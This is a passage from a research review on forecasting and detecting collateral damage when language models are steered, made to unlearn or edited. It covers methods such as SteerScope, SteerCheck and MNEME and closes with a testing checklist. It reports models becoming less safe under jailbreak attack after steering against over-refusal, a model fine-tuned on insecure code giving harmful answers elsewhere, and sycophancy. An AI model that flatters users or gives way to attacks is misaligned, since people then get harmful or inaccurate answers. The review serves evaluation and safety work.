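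Billa then tested 24 simple contrasts, such as Europe against Asia and metal against wood. Contrasts with a higher peak score were easier to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Many contrasts scored close to zero on both measures, which inflates these correlations. Among contrasts with a peak score above 10%, the correlation was 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B.

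A trained classifier was a much worse guide, because it could tell the groups apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering did nothing. Braun found that a classifier could separate the examples even for behaviours that were hard to steer. Hase and colleagues found that the layer where a fact was found wasn't necessarily the best place to edit it.

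This is also the only forecast here that researchers have tested across model families. Scores from Gemma-2-2B predicted which contrasts would steer well in Qwen2.5-7B (0.85) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.88) about as well as those models' own scores did. That fits Tan and colleagues' finding that the same behaviours tend to be hard to steer in different models. But the forecast covers only one-token answers, and it ranks concepts without giving the steering strength that the new model can tolerate.

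Billa also measured damage, as the change in next-token probabilities on 50 unrelated prompts. Across 27 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, this change had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the length of the steering vector. The vector for mammals versus birds had a length of 58 and caused a change of 0.010. The one for Europe versus Asia was about twice as long, at 113, and caused a change of 0.059. This roughly fits Taimeskhanov and colleagues' calculation that damage grows with the square of the dose when the dose is small. Length is easy to measure before steering, but comparisons between models would need to use relative strength.

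The logit-lens score is less useful for predicting damage. It correlated at 0.63 to 0.65 with "efficiency", the intended effect divided by the change on unrelated prompts. Because the score predicts the intended effect, it would correlate somewhat with this ratio even if it were unrelated to damage.

Two other approaches also predict success. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) examines directions from sparse autoencoders and finds that how closely other directions cluster around each one helps predict success. How often directions are active together was not a reliable predictor, partly because 59 of the 75 directions were never active on the 99 reference prompts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses hidden states to predict whether a steering attempt will succeed before the model finishes its answer. This could save computing time, but the prediction can be made only after steering has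 begun.

### Which other behaviours will change?

Ong and colleagues forecast side effects directly. To test the forecasts, they steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards about 50 behaviours each, and a judge model rated the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant.

The cosine between two steering vectors, a common shortcut for predicting whether they will have similar effects, explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best variant explained 23%. One reason is that side effects don't always run both ways. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction also predicted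 changes in refusal poorly, so a low value doesn't show that the vector is safe.

Their own forecast has two parts, both fitted to between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from the unsteered model:

- **A map W** predicts the hidden state four or five layers after the steering layer.
- **A probe r** for each behaviour estimates from that later state how strongly the answer shows the behaviour.

If v is the steering vector, the predicted side effect is the dot product of Wv and r. A positive value means the affected behaviour should increase. Unlike a cosine, this value depends on which behaviour is steered and which is affected, so the predicted effect of steering A on B can have the opposite sign to that of steering B on A.

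For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. For behaviours whose steering results the method had not used, its ranking of side effects had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. Estimated agreement between repeated measurements was 0.83 to 0.91, so the method still missed most of what could be predicted.

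The size of a side effect depended mainly on the affected behaviour. Some behaviours changed a lot whatever the researchers steered. Ranking behaviours by how much they usually changed identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did, but that ranking requires results from earlier steering.

The forecast doesn't cover loss of fluency, because the researchers kept the steering strength below the point where text degraded. Depending on the behaviour, that limit was 0.008 to 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.3 to 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, even though the researchers had scaled the strengths to make layers comparable. They found these limits by steering, so a developer with a new model would have to steer it to find its limits, and would also have to refit W and the probes.

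### Auditing a forget set

*PreUnlearn* is the most direct attempt to forecast damage from unlearning. It sorts Wikipedia passages into ten topics and draws 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. It unlearns each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own logits.

The damage extends beyond the forget set to other passages on the same topic and to passages on other topics. After gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose by a factor of 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on the same topic and 2.4 on other topics. The average damage decreased in this order for both models and all three methods.

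The quantity to predict is a damage ratio:

log(rise in perplexity on the test passages) / log(rise in perplexity on the forget set)

A ratio of 0 means no damage on the test passages, and a ratio of 1 means as much damage on them as on the forget set. The ratio calculated from the Llama averages is about 0.8 for passages on the same topic and 0.5 for passages on other topics.

The predictor uses 80 features of the two sets of text, such as their lengths, their variety of wording, and the distance between their average embeddings from a separate, small model. That distance was the most predictive single feature, and collateral harm was greater when the sets were closer. The features include no hidden states or gradients from the model that will undergo unlearning.

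The table shows the share of variation in the damage ratio that the best of three types of predictor explained. The first column gives results from holding out one topic at a time, and the second gives results from testing on a tenth topic set aside from the start.

| Model and method | Topics held out in turn | Separate topic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 82% | 71% |
| Llama, NPO | 82% | 58% |
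| Llama, UNDIAL | 85% | 87% |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 87% | 75% |
| Qwen, NPO | 53% | 69% |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 83% | 89% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which type of predictor to use. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the three types explained 26%, 50% and 75% of the variation on the separate topic.

A simpler baseline used only the average positions of the two sets. On Llama, its rank correlation with the actual damage was 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. The full predictor scored 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59, so its other features improved predictions for gradient ascent and NPO but not for UNDIAL. Elsewhere the paper reports much higher rank correlations, up to 0.93 for gradient ascent, and doesn't explain the difference. The higher figures may include more comparisons between near and distant topics, which are easier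 to rank than two passages at a similar distance.

Even an accurate damage ratio doesn't give the amount of damage, because that also depends on how much perplexity rises on the forget set, which the developer learns only by running the unlearning. Gradient ascent raised perplexity on the forget set by a factor of 5.2 in Llama and 12.9 in Qwen. With a damage ratio of 0.5 in both, perplexity on the test passages would rise by a factor of 2.3 in Llama and 3.6 in Qwen.

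The forecast also takes a lot of computation to set up. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each model and method, using results from 90 unlearning runs. They didn't test whether a predictor trained on Llama works on Qwen, and they didn't include RMU. The forecast therefore suits a developer who expects many removal requests for one model, but is little help with the first request for a new model.

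### Overlap inside the model

Other studies look for overlap in the model's representations. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows mathematically why this overlap should matter, starting with linear regression. Suppose the example to forget has the features (1, 0), and two retained examples have (0.9, 0.44) and (0.1, 0.99). A training step on the forgotten example that changes its prediction by 1 changes the other two predictions by 0.9 and 0.1, because each change is proportional to the dot product with the forgotten example's features. The paper proves that the unwanted part of the damage, measured as the difference from a model retrained without the example, also concentrates on nearby examples.

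Language models show the same pattern. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), answers to retained examples changed more after unlearning when the examples were closer to the forget set in representation space, as measured by word overlap with the original model's answers. The method therefore samples those examples more often during training. *GONE* (2026) compares retained facts by their average cosine similarity to the facts to forget. After unlearning, the probability of the right answer differed by about 10% between the most and least similar quarters. This difference is real but too small to reliably predict which individual facts will be harmed.

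A developer can also use gradients to predict collateral harm, which takes the loss function into account. The gradient of the loss on an example shows how a small change in each weight would affect that loss. If g is the gradient for the forget set and r the gradient for a retained example, one small step of gradient ascent on the forget set with step size η raises the retained example's loss by about η(g · r). A developer can calculate this without changing the model. But the approximation holds only for a small step, and unlearning often takes hundreds of steps, during which both gradients change. Zhao and colleagues' formula, which is meant to cover the whole course of training, depends on the settings as well as the overlap.

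### What a developer can measure on a new model

| Measurement | What it predicts | Evidence across families |
|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | Whether RMU's coefficient is large enough at a given layer | Tested layer by layer in Zephyr-7B |
| Directional agreement and signal-to-noise ratio | How well a behaviour steers | Similar correlations in Llama, Qwen and Gemma |
| Logit-lens accuracy | Which concepts steer well | Gemma scores predicted results in Qwen and Llama |
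| Length of the steering vector | Change on unrelated prompts | Measured in Gemma-2-2B |
| Propagation map and probes | Whether other behaviours increase or decrease | Fitted separately to two Gemma models and one Qwen |
| Distance between texts | Relative damage from unlearning | Fitted separately to Llama and Qwen |
| Similarity of hidden states | Which retained examples suffer most | Ranks examples within one model |

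Directional agreement and the activation norm need only the unmodified model and some example texts. The text-distance forecast also needs results from earlier unlearning runs on the same model. The researchers in these studies never fitted a forecast of damage on one model family and then tested it on another.

Such a test would be hard to pass, because most of these measurements rank concepts or examples within one model. Predicting which family will be badly damaged requires a measure of how much damage each model can absorb. With the same texts and settings, Adaptive RMU at layer 11 badly damaged Mistral-7B and barely affected Llama-3-8B. A predictor based only on the texts would have made the same prediction for both.

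## How can collateral harm be detected afterwards?

No method yet predicts how much an intervention will damage a new model, so developers have to test the model after changing it. The first test is for fluency, because garbled text distorts other results, such as refusal rates.

### Two ways to use perplexity

Researchers often check a steered model's fluency by measuring the perplexity of its text under a second, unmodified model. Macocco and colleagues compared this measure with a judge model's fluency ratings across 48 combinations of model and method and found a rank correlation of zero.

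Perplexity was misleading for both repetitive and well-formed text. A text that kept repeating "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of only 4.29, because repetition is easy to predict, while the question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had a perplexity of 50.31. Fluent text with unusual vocabulary also tended to have high perplexity.

A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, correlated at 0.81 with judged fluency. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. A ten-word sentence with six different words scores 0.6. If the model writes that sentence ten times, the score falls to 0.06.

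This comparison depends on the judge's accuracy, so the researchers rated 1,200 texts themselves without knowing which model or method had produced them. They gave the same fluency score as the judge about 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62 (kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance and 1 when it is perfect). Agreement was lower on whether a text followed the prompt (kappa 0.46), partly because the judge gave full marks to texts that only explained the request.

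The type-token ratio suits these experiments because the steered models mostly failed by producing repetitive text. Like RWKU's fluency score, it would not detect nonsense that uses varied words. A fair comparison also needs texts of similar length, because common words recur and lower the ratio as texts get longer.

Perplexity can reveal that an edited model has collapsed if researchers measure how well that model predicts existing text. Yang and colleagues did this with sentences from books, encyclopedia articles and web pages. Because the text is fixed, a damaged model can't improve its score by writing predictable sentences. The number of sentences tested made little difference to how well perplexity tracked other abilities, so a small sample is enough for a quick check.

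An automatic fluency score based on the variety of word sequences would not have been enough to detect the collapse. The score was only 5% lower for the GPT-2 XL model that collapsed after the edit about Motion than for the one that still worked normally after the edit about Vanderbilt University.

Perplexity on fixed text reveals damage only in the subjects that the text covers. For example, perplexity on encyclopedia text barely rose when NPO damaged Llama-3.1-8B. A developer therefore needs to test on fixed texts about subjects close to the target as well as general ones, and to check separately what the model writes.

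### Stronger effects, more harm

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang et al., October 2026) presents a wider set of tests called SteerScope. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning for comparison, and uses 15 measures. One is for the intended effect, eleven are for side effects, and three are for how well the results carry over to other languages and how much they depend on the training examples.

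The main task was to make a model bring a concept into its answers, and a judge model scored the results from 0 to 2. The side-effect score is the average of the eleven side effects, so 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of each measure's range. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. For example, the method A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.30 on Gemma-2-9B, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

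No activation steering method had a stronger effect than a written instruction without also doing more harm. This result doesn't depend much on counting all side effects equally. It held on both models for over 99.8% of a million random sets of weights used to average the side effects. With random weights that put most of the emphasis on a few measures, it held in 89% of cases on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

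The result may not apply to removing a behaviour. Macocco and colleagues also found that prompting and fine-tuning worked better than steering for adding a concept, but steering worked better for reducing toxicity.

An average can hide severe damage. A model with an average loss of 0.12 might have lost 12% of the range on every measure, or it might have lost one ability completely and a third of another. The ranking of methods also changed from one measure to the next. The ranking on refusal of harmless requests had a weak or negative correlation with most of the others, so a method that does well on knowledge and fluency could still make a model over-cautious.

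The researchers set each method's strength using English prompts, then repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives the changes on the 0-to-2 scale for four methods on Gemma-2-2B, with the English figure first and the average for the other languages second.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance to the prompt lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
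| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

Testing only in English would have missed the extra harm in the other languages. With difference-of-means steering, the concept appeared just as strongly in those languages as in English, but the losses of relevance and fluency were both more than twice as large. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, 11 reduced relevance more outside English and 9 reduced fluency more.

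SteerScope can't show how side effects differ between families, because both of its models are Gemma 2, a family that responded unusually strongly to steering in earlier comparisons. Its comparison of sizes is also imperfect, because SteerScope steered both models at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% through the larger.

### When the ordinary checks pass

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, compared four models from three families. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

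- **General specificity:** the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities.
- **Control specificity:** it keeps behaviour closely related to the target. If steering is meant to reduce over-refusal, the model should still refuse harmful requests.
- **Robust specificity:** it keeps that related behaviour when conditions change, for instance when someone tries to get around its safeguards.

Researchers used five methods to reduce over-refusal and measured how often the models responded safely to harmful requests, first with plain requests and then under attack. The table gives the share of safe responses before the methods were applied and the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points.

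| Model | Plain requests | Change | Under attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

Every method made every model less safe under attack, but a developer who tested only plain requests would have approved most of these interventions. The two Llama models started 37 points apart, so these figures don't support a single safety ranking by family.

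Goyal and Daumé found that the hidden states of harmful requests used in attacks lie close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model comply with harmless requests may therefore make it comply with the harmful ones too. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states, not an experiment that changes their positions.

Robustness also fell in a test that involved no attack. The researchers steered the same models to rely on a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models still answered questions about as accurately as before when they were given no passage, but accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points when the passage was on a related subject and didn't contain the answer. For example, a question might ask who won a basketball championship in 1994 while the passage names the 1996 winner.

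General abilities mostly survived, with one exception in the over-refusal test. A method that trains the steering vector directly on example answers cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33% and raised the perplexity of its answers from 3.8 to 16.0. The other three models were not damaged comparably. In the test with passages, the same method badly damaged Llama-3.1-8B and hardly affected Qwen's MMLU score, so the over-refusal result doesn't show that Qwen is fragile in general.

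Steering strength may explain part of the first collapse. The researchers chose strengths by comparing the models' compliance on harmless and harmful requests, without considering fluency. This gave Qwen a coefficient of 3 for that method, compared with 0.5 for both Llama models.

Some of the passes are weak evidence. Gemma scored 29% on MMLU before steering, close to chance, and 0% on mathematics because it didn't follow the required answer format, so neither score could fall much. The fluency check measured perplexity on model-generated text, so it could have missed repetition. Four of Gemma's five fluency changes are identical in the two steering tasks, which suggests a copying error.

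### Would any vector have done the same?

When steering changes a model's behaviour, the cause may be the concept the vector represents or the disturbance from adding any vector at all. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) separates the two by comparing a real steering vector with control vectors that disturb the model equally.

They measure disturbance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after steering:

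KL = Σ p log(p/p′)

Here p is a token's original probability, p′ is its probability under steering, and the sum covers all tokens. If steering changes a choice between two tokens from 50–50 to 71–29, the divergence is about 0.1. The researchers adjusted the strength of every vector until the average divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. This is fairer than giving the vectors equal lengths, because equally long vectors can affect the output very differently.

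Luo and colleagues compared a steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with three kinds of control vectors, 320 of each. The first kind pointed in random directions. The second kind randomly combined the eight directions in which the model's activations vary most. The third kind were built from the same pairs of examples as the steering vector, but with the positive and negative examples swapped in some pairs at random.

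The real vector changed the behaviour score by 4.23. The table shows how the controls compared.

| Control vectors | Effect that 95% stayed below | Controls that beat the real vector | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within the main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Randomly swapped pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

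Even the completely random vectors produced an average change of 1.12, about a quarter of the real effect. Without controls, researchers might have attributed all of the change to the concept.

The controls with swapped pairs came closest, but many of them still contained the concept. Suppose three pairs of examples all differ by exactly (1, 0). After random swaps, their average difference is (1, 0), (1/3, 0) or the opposite of one of these, so rescaling it gives either the original vector or its exact opposite. All four controls that beat the real vector had a cosine above 0.8 with it, so they were nearly copies. Researchers who use this kind of control should report how closely the controls resemble the real vector.

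Reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90, which is further evidence that its direction matters. But the real vector failed the full test, which the researchers had fixed in advance. Its average effect didn't clearly exceed that of the swapped-pair controls, and on the questions that responded worst it did no better than any of the controls. The test can be passed, since vectors that switched the output from English to French passed it in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

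Another check tested 64 facts, each with one prompt where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering improved the results in all four cases when the user was wrong, but made them worse in three of the four when the user was right. The vector may have made the model more likely to disagree with any user, which would look like honesty in a test where every user is mistaken.

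The ranking of the two models also reversed when people read their written answers. Only Qwen had passed the check on scored answers, and only with one of the scoring methods. In written answers to a mistaken user, DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often, and Qwen only 2 points more often. Neither did worse when the user was right. An automatic judge was too inaccurate to resolve the disagreement. Its F1, a measure of accuracy, was 0.56 against human ratings, far below the 0.80 the researchers had required. A different judge on a different task may therefore not reach the agreement that Macocco and colleagues found for theirs.

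Luo and colleagues used the controls to study the intended effect, but the same comparison could help explain side effects. If a steering vector and random vectors with the same KL divergence all lower mathematics scores by five points, the size of the disturbance probably causes the harm, and weaker steering may help. If only the steering vector lowers the scores, a developer may need a different direction.

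### Looking for effects that nobody expected

A benchmark can detect harm only to the abilities it tests. *Reviving Your MNEME* describes a tool, MNEME, that compares a model's hidden states before and after a change to its weights and flags where harm may have occurred.

The researchers run the original and changed models on the same 200 million tokens of general text or conversation and record the hidden states at layer 14. They then train a crosscoder, a network related to the sparse autoencoder, on these states. The crosscoder encodes both models' states together as a few active features from a dictionary of about 100,000, then rebuilds each model's state from those features using that model's own set of directions.

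If a feature needs a long direction to rebuild the original model's state but a short one to rebuild the changed model's, the change has weakened that feature. Another language model reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly, describes what they share, and assigns the description to a broad category, such as chemistry or religion. MNEME doesn't need the data that the developer used to change the model, which helps outside auditors.

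The researchers applied RMU to three models and checked whether MNEME's categories matched the MMLU subjects on which the models had become worse. Accuracy was 96% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, 98% for Zephyr-7B and 92% for Llama-3-8B. Random selection scored 47%, and GPT-4o's guesses about which categories were related to the unlearned topic were also much less accurate than MNEME's results. The abstract gives a maximum accuracy of 95%, lower than two of these figures, without explaining the difference.

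These results show that MNEME can find harm that MMLU also detects. A better test of its purpose used a Qwen model that the researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code. The fine-tuning also made the model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. MNEME identified 68% of the harmful behaviours, compared with 28% for GPT-4o's guesses. Accuracy and recall were identical and precision was 100%, so the test apparently contained no negative cases and couldn't measure how often MNEME raises false alarms.

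MNEME had no advantage over GPT-4o's guesses when the side effect was easy to predict. After ordinary fine-tuning weakened the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat, MNEME scored 93% and GPT-4o scored 94%. Training a crosscoder for each changed model takes a lot of compute. A weakened feature doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability, but a developer can use MNEME's list to decide which further tests to run.

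### A test sequence for a new model family

A developer who moves an intervention to a new model family can combine these checks with those from earlier studies. Results from the later steps mean little without the first three. The developer should decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results, as Luo and colleagues did. If the model fails the fluency check at step 4, the developer should return to step 2.

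1. **Run every test on the unmodified model.** Gemma-2-2B already scored 0% on mathematics before Goyal and Daumé steered it, so the test could not have revealed a loss.

2. **Choose the layer and strength again, using separate examples.** The same coefficient meant very different relative strengths in Shi's two models, and moving AnchorRep's target by one layer made Phi-3 garble nearly half of its answers.

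3. **Confirm the intended effect, and compare families where that effect is equally strong.** The tuned models that Macocco and colleagues steered stayed fluent largely because steering hardly affected them.

4. **Check fluency on fixed text and in the model's own writing.** Perplexity on fixed text revealed a collapse in GPT-2 XL that the locality score missed, and free writing revealed repetition after SimNPO that MMLU missed.

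5. **Send harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and count refusals and garbled answers separately.** One rerouted Llama-3 refused far less often than the original but garbled most of its answers.

6. **Test knowledge close to the target, and put words from the target into unrelated questions.** Mentioning an edited fact, or a term from the forget set, made changed models fail unrelated questions.

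7. **Repeat the tests under attack, with irrelevant passages and in other languages.** Goyal and Daumé found large losses of safety under attack in models that still handled plain harmful requests well. SteerScope found that the damage from difference-of-means steering more than doubled outside English.

8. **For steering, add control vectors with the same KL divergence, and test the opposite situation.** Random vectors produced a quarter of the apparent effect in Qwen3-14B. Prompts with a correct user revealed that steering against sycophancy could make a model disagree with true statements.

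9. **After a change to the weights, look for unexpected effects and repeat the tests after every further change.** MNEME found weakened subjects without using the unlearning data. With the editing method PMET, Mistral stopped producing answers within 20 edits.
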